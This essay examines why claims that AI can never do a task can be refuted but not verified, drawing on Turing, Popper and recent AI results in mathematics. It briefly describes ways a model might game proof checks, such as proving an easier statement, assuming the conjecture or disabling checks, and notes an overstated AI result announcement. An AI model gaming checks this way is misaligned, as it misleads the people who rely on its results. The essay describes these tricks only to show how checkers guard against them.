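# Why impossibility claims about AI can be refuted but never confirmed

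## What an impossibility claim says and what could settle it

An impossibility claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that no machine of some kind can do a given task. People have made such claims since the first electronic computers, and by 1950 there were enough of them for the British mathematician Alan Turing to treat them as a type. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave them the general form "you will never be able to make one to do X" and listed some of the things his contemporaries substituted for X: be kind, learn from experience, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, enjoy strawberries and cream, fall in love, do something truly new, and make mistakes. He remarked that people usually offered no support for these claims.

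People have since filled the blank in other ways. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) recalls predictions that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a professional Go player of the ninth dan, the highest rank. Machines have now done both. Other claims have not been refuted. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the view that artificial general intelligence, a machine intelligence as broad as a human's, is impossible and not just far off, because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model.

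A single genuine success refutes the claim that AI can never do something, but no number of failures can confirm it, because a later machine might succeed. This asymmetry comes from the claim's logical form, and small changes in wording can remove or reverse it.

### Machines, task, standard, time limit

Anyone who claims, in the form Turing described, that a machine will never do X has to specify four things: the task, which machines are meant, how good a performance would count as success, and whether there is a time limit. Most people name the task but seldom state the other three.

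Turing wanted his definition of a machine to allow every kind of engineering technique, even one whose results the engineers cannot explain, but to exclude human beings born in the usual way. These wishes conflict, because engineers might some day raise a complete person from a single skin cell, and nobody would call that building a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers. Any digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other, so he reduced the question to whether one particular computer would succeed if given enough storage, enough speed and a suitable programme. On this reading, "no machine can do X" covers every programme that anybody could ever write.

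His list also shows that the name of a task can be ambiguous. "Make mistakes" could refer to breakdowns, such as electrical faults. The abstract machines that philosophers often discuss never make mistakes in this sense, because their definition excludes breakdowns. The phrase could also refer to false conclusions, which a machine can produce by repeatedly typing "0 = 1". So the claim that machines cannot make mistakes is either true by definition, with no bearing on engineering, or plainly false, as a simple program can show.

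An impossibility claim must also specify how broad the task is. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, a study of Turing's proposal, describes how the mathematician Max Newman distinguished two questions in 1949. One was whether machines can imitate all kinds of thought (logical, poetical, reflective), and the other was whether they can imitate anything that deserves to be called thought. If a machine learns to play good chess, and good chess takes thought, this refutes a sceptic who had claimed that machines can imitate no kind of thought, but not one who had claimed only that they cannot imitate every kind.

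One of Turing's own forecasts is the best early model for stating a standard of success and a time limit, although it predicts that machines will succeed. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits to do well at his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell the machine from the human being. Doing well meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. Every number in the forecast is debatable, but around the year 2000 anybody with a suitable computer and some volunteers could have checked it.

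The choice of verb also matters. "No machine will ever do X" covers only the machines that people actually build. "No machine can do X" also covers machines that nobody ever builds. Turing was interested in this broader question, asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well". A machine that does X would refute both claims. If no machine ever does X, the first claim is true, but the second may still be false. For example, Turing thought that somebody might possibly make a machine that enjoys strawberries and cream, but that any attempt would be idiotic. If such a machine is possible but nobody ever builds one, it is true that no machine will ever enjoy strawberries and cream, but false that no machine can.

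Saying that AI is far from doing something is different from saying that it can never do it. In a 2022 article, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from his dream task, which was to take one of his papers, fill in the details of its informal proofs and verify them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, he admitted that in less than five years AI models were finding the proofs themselves. Fortnow had badly misjudged how far off the task was, but he had not called it impossible, so the models did not refute an impossibility claim.

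### Refuting, verifying and supporting

In ordinary speech, people don't clearly distinguish three ways evidence can bear on a claim. Evidence refutes a claim if it shows that the claim is false, verifies it if it shows conclusively that the claim is true, and supports it if it makes the claim more probable without verifying it. Philosophers often call support "confirmation", which is confusing because outside philosophy "confirmed" usually means "shown to be true". The statement that nobody can ever confirm an impossibility claim is defensible only if it means that nobody can verify one by observation.

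According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the logical empiricists of the early twentieth century at first held that a statement has meaning only if someone could in principle verify it. That rule would rule out "all swans are white", since nobody can inspect every swan, and much of science for the same reason. They later dropped it and spoke of degrees of confirmation. Popper, their critic, denied that evidence ever gives grounds for thinking a theory true, or even probably true.

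Most people who think about open problems do change their views in response to evidence, as P versus NP illustrates. This mathematical question is roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of searching for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, which is an impossibility claim about algorithms because it means that no efficient method exists. He notes that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails.

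The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 97 per cent confident that P ≠ NP. He lowered this to 95 when the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow algorithms for NP-complete problems must be. He raised it to 96 in November 2026, when AI systems from both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Both results changed his confidence, but P versus NP is still open. Support differs from verification in kind, not only in amount, because a person can be 96 or even 99.9 per cent confident and still be wrong.

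### One success against any number of failures

The logic takes only a few lines. Write D(m) for "machine m does X". The impossibility claim is then

∀m ¬D(m), "for every machine m, m does not do X",

and its denial is

∃m D(m), "there is some machine m that does X".

A statement of the first form is a universal claim, which is about every member of an unlimited class. A statement of the second form is an existential claim, which says that at least one thing of some kind exists at some place and time. Whatever X is, exactly one of the two statements is true.

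Now suppose that one machine, *a*, does X. Then D(*a*) holds, so some machine does X and the impossibility claim is false. The argument uses no information about any other machine, so it does not matter how many had failed before, how long people had been trying, or how rare the success is.

Suppose instead that *n* machines, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, have each failed to do X. To conclude that no machine does X, we must also assume that these are all the machines there are or ever will be. No amount of testing can establish that, because we cannot test machines that have not been built yet. Further failures may well support the claim, and how strongly they do so is a question about probability. A mathematical proof can sometimes justify the conclusion because it can cover an unlimited class of machines. So although *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* is scornful of the word "never",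 it includes two limits for machines of any kind: they will not break the laws of physics, and they will not compute what no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, shows how abruptly the first argument can apply. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounts a dinner in November 2026 at which someone asked him how long it would be before an AI proved the hypothesis, and suggested several more years. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things. The next morning he woke to the news that Levent Alpöge had got Anthropic's models to produce a proof of a generalised version, along with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This refuted the claim that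 no machine would ever prove the hypothesis, even though people, including many very good mathematicians, had failed to prove it for over a century and a half. It also verified the opposite claim, that some machine one day would.

### Popper's prohibitions and a cabinetmaker

The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, found the same pattern in the laws of nature. A law is a universal statement, and one can rewrite any such statement as a denial that something exists. The conservation of energy becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine". Popper thought laws are falsifiable because they resemble prohibitions in this way. Anyone who accepts a report of a perpetual motion machine in a particular place has to give up the law, though Popper wanted an effect that other people can repeat, not just a stray report. Impossibility claims about AI need no rewriting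 because they are already prohibitions in form.

From 1922 to 1924, Popper was apprenticed to Adalbert Pösch, a Viennese cabinetmaker who had spent many years working on models of a perpetual motion machine. In *Unended Quest*, Popper (1974) recalls Pösch telling him, "They say you can't make it, but once it's been made they'll talk different!"

Pösch was right about the logic. His years of failed models did not verify the law, and one working model would have refuted it. But he had no reason to expect a working model. The law was supported by the rest of physics, and hardly at all by the failures of cabinetmakers. Someone who claims today that machines will never do X is in the same logical position as the people Pösch was complaining about. The form of the claim doesn't show whether it has support comparable to what physics gave the law.

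Popper called both universal and existential statements "unilaterally decidable", which means that observation can settle each of them in only one direction. Nobody can search the whole world to establish that something does not exist, has never existed and never will, so a failed search can neither verify a universal statement nor falsify an existential one.

| | A machine does X | No machine has done X so far |
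|---|---|---|
| "No machine does X, ever" | refuted | still open |
| "Some machine does X, some day" | verified | still open |

The logic itself is therefore symmetrical, as Popper pointed out. In the text of his book, he attributed the asymmetry to his criterion for telling science from non-science, which admits only statements that observation could falsify. In a note he added later, he attributed it to the kind of evidence scientists use. They test claims with singular statements, which report that something happened in a particular place. Such statements can falsify a universal claim but not verify it, and can verify an existential claim but not falsify it.

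The asymmetry does not favour the optimists in arguments about AI, because an optimist who says "some day" without giving a date makes a claim that no failure can refute. Gonçalves applies this to the 1949 dispute between Turing and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who denied that a machine could think. On this analysis, Turing's position can be confirmed, in the sense of verified, but not refuted. Jefferson's is the reverse, so only a success could settle either claim.

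### Closing the list

All of this depends on the class of machines being unlimited. Popper contrasted two statements that textbooks of formal logic treat alike. One is that no harmonic oscillator (an idealised vibrating system) ever has less than a certain minimum energy. The other is that no human being now living on the earth is taller than, say, eight feet. The first is meant to hold at any place and time, while the second concerns a finite number of people, and somebody with enough time could measure them all. Popper called the second "numerically universal" and classed it with singular statements, because it can be replaced by a long conjunction stating that this person is not over eight feet, nor is that one, and so on through the list. Here we can add the premise that the list is complete, which was missing for machines.

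The claim that no machine will ever do X may be only numerically universal, since people will only ever build a finite number of machines. But that would not help anyone confirm it, because there is no point at which the list of machines is known to be complete. The stronger claim that no machine *can* do X also covers machines that people never build. Popper held that no argument can settle whether the laws of nature are strictly or only numerically universal, and that scientists have to decide this by agreement. With claims about AI, the claimant decides, and can make the list finite by limiting the claim to a particular system or to machines built before a given date.

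For example, let X be the task of settling P versus NP, one way or the other, with a proof that a proof checker accepts and without help from a proof that someone else has found. No machine had done this by early December 2026.

"No machine can ever settle P versus NP" is a universal claim. A proof by a single machine would refute it, but neither a hundred years of failed attempts nor the failure of every existing AI system would verify it.

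With a time limit, the claim becomes "no system released by the end of 2027 will settle P versus NP". This can almost be checked in January 2028, but the deadline applies only to the system's release, not to the proof. A system released in 2027 might produce its proof in 2029, when someone has found a better way to use it. If the claimant adds "by that date", the claim can be settled either way. A proof in time refutes it, and if the date passes without one, somebody can in principle confirm it by checking the released systems one by one. The claim also covers only released systems, so it would not be refuted if a company found the proof in 2027 with a model that it kept to itself.

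"This model cannot settle P versus NP" narrows the class to a single model, but the claim is still hard to verify because people can put the problem to the model in countless ways, give it tools and let it run for longer. Fixing the prompts, tools and running time in advance makes the number of cases finite, but it can still be very large. Turing calculated that the computer at Manchester, feeble by any later standard, had about 10^50,000 possible states. So a claim about one model can be verified in principle, but there are too many cases for anyone to check.

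Finally, "some machine will one day settle P versus NP" is the existential claim, the exact denial of "no machine will ever settle it". One proof by a machine would verify it, and no failure could refute it. Aaronson considered whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come the next day, the next month or in a year, and answered that nobody knows. If all those dates passed without a proof, the claim could still be true.

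The table compares these forms. It covers evidence from experiment and observation, not mathematical proof. The last row contains a claim with a different structure.

| Claim | Can it be refuted? | Can it be verified? |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can ever settle P versus NP | Yes, by one machine's proof | No |
| No system released by the end of 2027 will settle it by that date | Yes, by one such proof in time | Yes, once the date has passed |
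| This model cannot settle it | Yes, by one proof from this model | Only in principle, with its tools, inputs and running time fixed |
| Some machine will one day settle it | No | Yes, by one machine's proof |
| No machine can solve every problem that a human mathematician could solve | No | No |

People switch between claims with a time limit and claims without one, often without noticing. In December 2026 Fortnow wrote of P versus NP, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". A lifetime is an imprecise time limit, but it ends, so the claim will be settled. A month earlier, in Computational Complexity, he had written that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. That claim has no time limit, and people could disagree about how much human help "on its own" allows.

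The claim in the last row of the table can be neither conclusively refuted nor verified. To refute it, someone would need to show that a machine solves every problem a human mathematician could solve, and there is no end to the problems they would have to try. To verify it, someone would need to find, for each machine that could ever exist, such a problem that it cannot solve. A machine that solved whatever people gave it for years would be very strong evidence against the claim, but would not refute it. Many statements about artificial general intelligence have this structure because "general" adds an unlimited class of tasks to the unlimited class of machines, so refuting them also requires establishing a universal claim.

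The practical remedy is to close both lists, as people who bet money on the question have had to do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have bet on whether a computer will pass Turing's test by 2029, under rules set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). Because they chose one task and one date, one of them will have lost once the date passes. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) deals with the harder word "general". Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing a book of Pulitzer standard and making a discovery of Nobel standard. If AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus pays $2,000 to a charity; otherwise Brundage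 pays $20,000. Using a separate system for each task does not count. A panel of judges acceptable to both men decides the result.

This is about as careful as such claims get, but one clause still makes it hard to confirm that a task was impossible. Marcus and Brundage did not want a task to count as failed merely because nobody had tried it, so the judges have to ask what would have been technically feasible by the end of 2027 with modest resources, roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A finished screenplay or discovery can show that a task was feasible. If nobody has produced one, the judges must decide what the systems of 2027 could have done, and they can't determine that even from a complete record of what those systems did.

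## What counts as a demonstration

One demonstration can refute the claim that no machine can do X. A demonstration is a success at X itself that other people can check and repeat. A report that a machine did X is not enough, because it may be mistaken or may describe a different task that resembles X.

### Popper's reproducible effect

Whether a claim is falsifiable is a matter of logic, but scientists also need rules for deciding when they have falsified it. They must accept a report that contradicts the theory, but Popper thought this wasn't enough, because a few stray reports will hardly persuade anyone to reject a theory. He also required a "reproducible effect", described by a hypothesis that has passed tests of its own. A user's memory of a chatbot proving a hard theorem, in a conversation that nobody saved, is a stray report. But anyone with access to the model can test the hypothesis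 that it proves the theorem when given a particular prompt.

The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often someone must actually reproduce an effect before it counts as reproducible. Popper answered, "in some cases not even once". His example was a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, which would refute "all ravens are black". A visitor who goes to check may hear that the ravens have died, or that nobody at the zoo knows of them, but can still question witnesses and read documents to decide whether to believe the report. So Popper required only that other people can test the report, and repeating the effect is one way to do that.

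Many AI results come from models that outsiders cannot run. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the counterexample came from an internal model that the public could not use. Nine leading mathematicians published comments on the proof's correctness and importance, but nobody outside the company could repeat the performance, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that a machine had produced the proof.

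Sometimes another laboratory repeats the result. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI posted their computer-checked proofs of the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP within hours of each other. After that, one company's mistake about where its proof came from could no longer explain the result away.

### Luck and ability

Even a genuine success may be a fluke. The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who "may, once in a lifetime, hit the bull" without having the ability to hit it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses this example as an objection to the idea that being able to do something just means that it is possible for one to do it. On that idea, a single lucky throw would prove that the player can hit the bull, because whatever happens is possible.

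Kenny's objection matters here because "no machine can do X" has two readings. The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes a simple sense of ability, in which anybody who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll one, from an intentional sense, which requires some control over the result. A lucky success refutes the claim only in the simple sense. For the intentional sense, the philosopher Romy Jaster has proposed, roughly, that someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. A single success or failure can't settle whether the proportion is high enough. For example, a good golfer who misses an easy putt is still able to make such putts.

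Suppose a model succeeds at X on 2 per cent of tries, and that the tries are independent. The probability of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ,

which for *n* = 100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Somebody who gives the model one try will almost certainly see it fail. After 35 tries the odds of having seen a success are slightly better than even, and after a hundred a success is likely, along with some 98 failures. One genuine success among them refutes "no machine will ever do X". It does not refute "no machine does X reliably", and the failures are good evidence that this machine doesn't. A person who makes the second claim has to say what rate would count as reliable, because 2 per cent is useless for flying an aeroplane and may be splendid for proving theorems.

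Picking the best of many attempts works well for theorems because a program can check each proof and discard the bad ones. The model, the checking program and a hundred tries together form a system that succeeds 87 per cent of the time. If a mathematician has to read all hundred attempts to find the right one, the model has only produced a set of attempts that includes a correct proof, and the mathematician has identified it. Picking the best result afterwards is most misleading when chance could have produced it. If a thousand programs answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, so publishing only that program's answers demonstrates nothing.

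AI companies often publish successes without the number of tries. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents what the company calls a selection of results on long-standing problems. OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000, but the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said on how many other problems it had spent $2,000 without success. OpenAI gave a total in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that its model had produced results on 372 of roughly 4,000 open problems, with full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372. That is a full solution to about 6 per cent of the problems tried, which is the figure needed to estimate the model's chances on the next problem.

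### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Looking up an answer is a different task from working one out. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists many of them as solved or open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions, and Bloom had listed the problems as open because he did not know of the papers.

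The columnist Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own, but it seems fairer to blame the announcement. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was using ChatGPT to search the literature when it turned up a reference for one of the problems. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used it to look for lost solutions to others. The model succeeded at a useful task, finding papers that the list's curator had missed. That would refute a claim that no machine can find such papers, but it doesn't show whether a machine can solve an open problem.

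People who knew about this episode still made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a student who had been trying the problems on GPT-5.2 with his friend Liam Price, announced that it had solved Problem 333. Within hours another user of the site pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. That month a team led by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported on a search through 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. The team had solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more. So the claim that AI would never solve an open Erdős problem still stood in October 2025 but was refuted about three months later.

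Many of the problems that AI solved in this period were obscure. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that mathematicians had forgotten many of them until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make some exceptions, most notably the unit distance conjecture and two other famous problems on which mathematicians had published many papers.

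In August 2026, the research group Epoch AI fixed a list of 68 open conjectures and gave each of five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four models settled none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that less than three months later, 17 of the 68 had solutions from various sources, many of them from OpenAI's October release. The dates help to rule out copying, because none of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, before any of these solutions existed.

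A model that was not trained on the solution was still trained on the techniques, and Adamczewski and Bloom admit that it can be hard to tell a new idea from a repackaging of old ones. This difficulty matters a great deal for the claim, on Turing's list, that a machine will never do something truly new. It hardly affects a claim about solving the problem, since mathematicians build on known techniques too.

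### Help from people

A machine may also get credit for work that a person did. In a 2026 lecture summarised by Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao said that skilled mathematicians often run these projects, and that nobody can tell how much they steered the search unless they publish their prompts. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's October results came with the prompts.

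The mathematicians behind First Proof, a set of ten research problems, tried to rule out copying by choosing problems they had solved without publishing the answers. Human help was still possible. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes OpenAI's first attempts as a "chaotic sprint" in which people prompted the model in ways that broke the rules. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had thirty referees grade the answers without knowing whose they were. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. This is better evidence than the first round because nobody with an interest in the result operated the systems.

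Only some prompting is help of the relevant kind. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Such a prompt contains no mathematics. Price says that he doesn't know enough to verify the solutions he gets, so it is unlikely that he supplied the difficult ideas. A prompt that suggests which branch of mathematics to use, or points out the faulty step in a draft, does contribute mathematics. A useful test is whether the person's contribution would have been the hard part for a human mathematician solving the problem.

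### Tests that miss the task

People usually judge success by a test, and a machine can pass a test of X without doing X. HorizonMath, a collection of unsolved problems, includes some that ask for an exact formula for a number. A program checks each proposed formula by comparing its value with the number computed to many digits. A model could pass by writing out the digits, so HorizonMath uses a second AI model to reject such answers. Even a formula that passes without this shortcut is only a conjecture until someone proves it.

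The wording of a problem can also mislead. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements it had proved belonged to only seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same problem. The system had unambiguously solved four of the seven. In one of the others, Erdős had written "density" without saying which of several definitions he meant, and the answer depends on the definition. All nine proofs were correct, and four solved problems are enough to refute a claim that no machine could solve any, but whether the results refute a claim that AI would not solve five that month is open to dispute.

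The mismatch can also affect a whole dispute. For example, one person may offer a good conversation as proof of thought while another denies that conversation requires thought. They should settle whether it does before the test, because a sceptic who changes the task after a success is making a different claim.

### Which machine did it?

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, when the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent on it. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, in a run that ARC Prize verified. It scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup.

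The right score depends on what "machine" means in the claim. "No machine can get full marks on ARC-AGI-3" is false, because a model in an adapted setup is still a machine, and Turing wanted to allow every kind of engineering technique. This result doesn't refute "No model can get full marks on the standard setup." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the comparable example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She is able to serve in one sense but not in another. People who disagree about what a model can do are often disagreeing about whether to count its setup.

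There has to be some limit on what counts as part of the machine, or a setup that contained the answers would qualify. A reasonable rule is that software belongs to the machine if its makers fixed it before they saw the particular problems and used it unchanged on all of them. If they rewrote it after watching the model fail on a problem, they were helping with that problem. Under this rule, OpenAI's adapted setup would count as part of the machine if it supplied a better way of storing what the model has already seen, but not if it supplied hints about the test's puzzles.

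### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof that a computer can check avoids most of these difficulties. In ordinary mathematics, somebody has to read the proof, and expert readers are scarce. Bloom complains about papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked but no human will ever read. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, and anyone can rerun the check.

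Adamczewski and Bloom assume that a model may try to cheat. They keep their own copy of the conjecture and pass the model's work to a program called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement using only Lean's standard axioms. The program rejects a proof of a similar but easier theorem, a proof that takes the conjecture as an axiom, and a proof that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial. It also rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, in case the model switched off the checks. Readers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment they run in, but these are the same for every problem, and many people can inspect them.

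Luck and selection don't matter here. A model that finds a proof on its thousandth try has still found a proof, and the kernel can reject the other 999 attempts without a mathematician's help. Nobody needs to rerun the model to check the proof, which is useful when the model's owner has not released it.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, a few days after OpenAI's October release, 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet compared all the formal statements with the originals. Comparing them takes far less work than reading the proofs. One result, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page proof and a nine-line formal statement.

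Lean's kernel also cannot detect where a proof came from. It would accept one that a model had copied from a forgotten paper, or that a mathematician had typed in. To establish the source, people need the dates of the training data, a search of the literature and a record of the prompts. Most of the tasks on Turing's list, such as being kind or having a sense of humour, have no such checker. Somebody has to judge them, and that judgement is open to dispute in a way that a Lean proof is not.

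### Conditions for a refuting success

A success refutes the claim that no machine of some kind can do X if it meets these conditions:

1. The result is a case of X itself, by a standard that the claimant accepted beforehand.
2. Other people can check it, by examining what the machine produced or by running the machine again.
3. The machine did the difficult part. It did not copy the answer from its training data or its tools, unless X is the task of finding existing answers, and no person supplied the answer or picked it out of a heap by knowing what to look for.
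4. The whole system, with its tools and setup, is of the kind that the claim covers.
5. If the claim is that no machine can do X reliably, there is a record of every try, including the failures, and the success rate reaches the stated level.

People can be wrong about whether any of these conditions is met, so they may have to withdraw a refutation, as Barreto did with Problem 333. The success does not have to be quick, elegant or typical of the machine. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort behind OpenAI's October results at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. The results would have refuted the same impossibility claims if each had taken three years.

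## Claims that no result could refute

A demonstration can refute an impossibility claim only if it is clear what would count as success, and often it isn't. Some people name a task so vague that nobody could tell whether a machine had done it. Others change the task once a machine has done it, or pick an inner state, such as feeling, that behaviour cannot prove a machine has. The optimists' claim that machines will one day do something has the same fault, because no failure can refute it.

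### Von Neumann's demand

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a talk on computers in Princeton, and someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who was there, recalls the answer in his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). Von Neumann said that if the questioner would tell him "precisely what it is that a machine cannot do", he could always make a machine that did just that.

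This is fair as a demand for clearer wording. Popper asked the same of anybody who proposes a solution to a problem, because others can criticise it usefully only if it is "in a sufficiently definite form". "Machines can't really think" is not definite enough, because it doesn't specify what a machine would have to do. The questioner could therefore have rejected any machine von Neumann built.

Von Neumann's statement goes too far as a promise, because people can say precisely what would count as success without knowing how to achieve it. A proof checker could verify a proof that P ≠ NP, but nobody can write down the steps for finding one. Von Neumann could keep his promise only if the questioner described how to do the task. Jaynes seems to have read it that way, since he made an exception for operations that nobody can describe in detail. That exception now looks too generous to the sceptics,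 because machines have learned from examples to tell cats from dogs in photographs, which nobody can describe in detail how to do. A sceptic should therefore have to say how to recognise success, but not how to achieve it.

When sceptics don't say precisely what their claim means, their opponents choose a reading for them. Turing's list of things machines supposedly could never do included being the subject of their own thought. He replied that a machine might help to write its own programmes or predict the effects of changes to its structure, and that in this sense it would be its own subject matter. He took the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour to mean only that they lack storage. A sceptic could object to both readings, but would then have to supply better ones.

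### Changing the task after a success

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, noticed that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the problem as evidence of intelligence. They did this with chess, reading printed text and recognising speech. Others call this habit the AI effect. The roboticist Rodney Brooks explained it by saying that once people see how a system works, they call it just computation. Turing had met the same reaction by 1950. He wrote that explaining how a machine might do one of the things on his list made little impression, because people thought that the method, being mechanical, "is really rather base".

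People usually summarize the AI effect as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", a line they attribute to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Under this definition, the claim that no machine is intelligent is always true, but only because it is compatible with every machine that anyone could build.

Still, people who drop a test after a machine passes it may have a good reason. They chose the test because, in people, the ability it measures goes together with other abilities. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other mathematics too. A pocket calculator isn't, so multiplication is a poor test of mathematical talent in machines, and having once believed in it is no reason to keep using it. But it is hard to tell this kind of correction from an attempt to evade refutation.

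### Popper's rule, tried on chess

Popper knew that anyone can rescue a theory from a counterexample, without contradicting themselves, by adding an assumption or redefining a word. In section 20 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he proposed rules against this. People may change a definition, but they must then treat the theory as new and test it again. They may add an assumption only if it leaves the theory at least as falsifiable as before, and preferably more so.

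Suppose a sceptic says that no machine will ever beat the world chess champion. When a machine does, the sceptic says instead that no machine will ever both beat the champion and hold a good conversation. The new claim forbids less, because any machine that refuted it would also refute the old claim, while a machine that could only play chess would refute only the old one. Adding requirements to a task always has this effect, so a sceptic who does nothing else breaks Popper's rule. To follow the rule, the sceptic has to forbid something that the old claim allowed.

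Chess as a sign of general intelligence is a harder case because two claims were involved. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". A sceptic who agreed with them could have argued as follows:

1. No machine will ever have general intelligence.
2. Any machine that beats the world chess champion has general intelligence.
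3. Therefore no machine will ever beat the world chess champion.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. That refuted the conclusion, so at least one of the premises had to be false, but the result did not show which. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess, which showed that the second premise was false. The sceptic could therefore legitimately keep the first.

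Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made this correction in public. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. When Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now thought a machine could play chess without thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

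After such a correction, the first premise needs a new test. A sceptic might say that chess had yielded to brute search, but that no machine would beat a champion at go, which has far too many possible moves to search that way. This claim rules out something new, so it follows Popper's rule. It was also false, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo showed in 2016 by beating Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. If the sceptic had said instead that no machine would ever play chess with real understanding, neither Deep Blue nor anything since could have refuted the claim, because it rules out nothing that anybody could observe.

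The comparison with Deep Blue came up again when Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof amazing but likened it to the 1997 match because he saw both as feats of brute force that might not carry over to much else. Alpöge, a very talented mathematician, had guided the work for months. The work also depended on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and fields such as medicine have nothing comparable.

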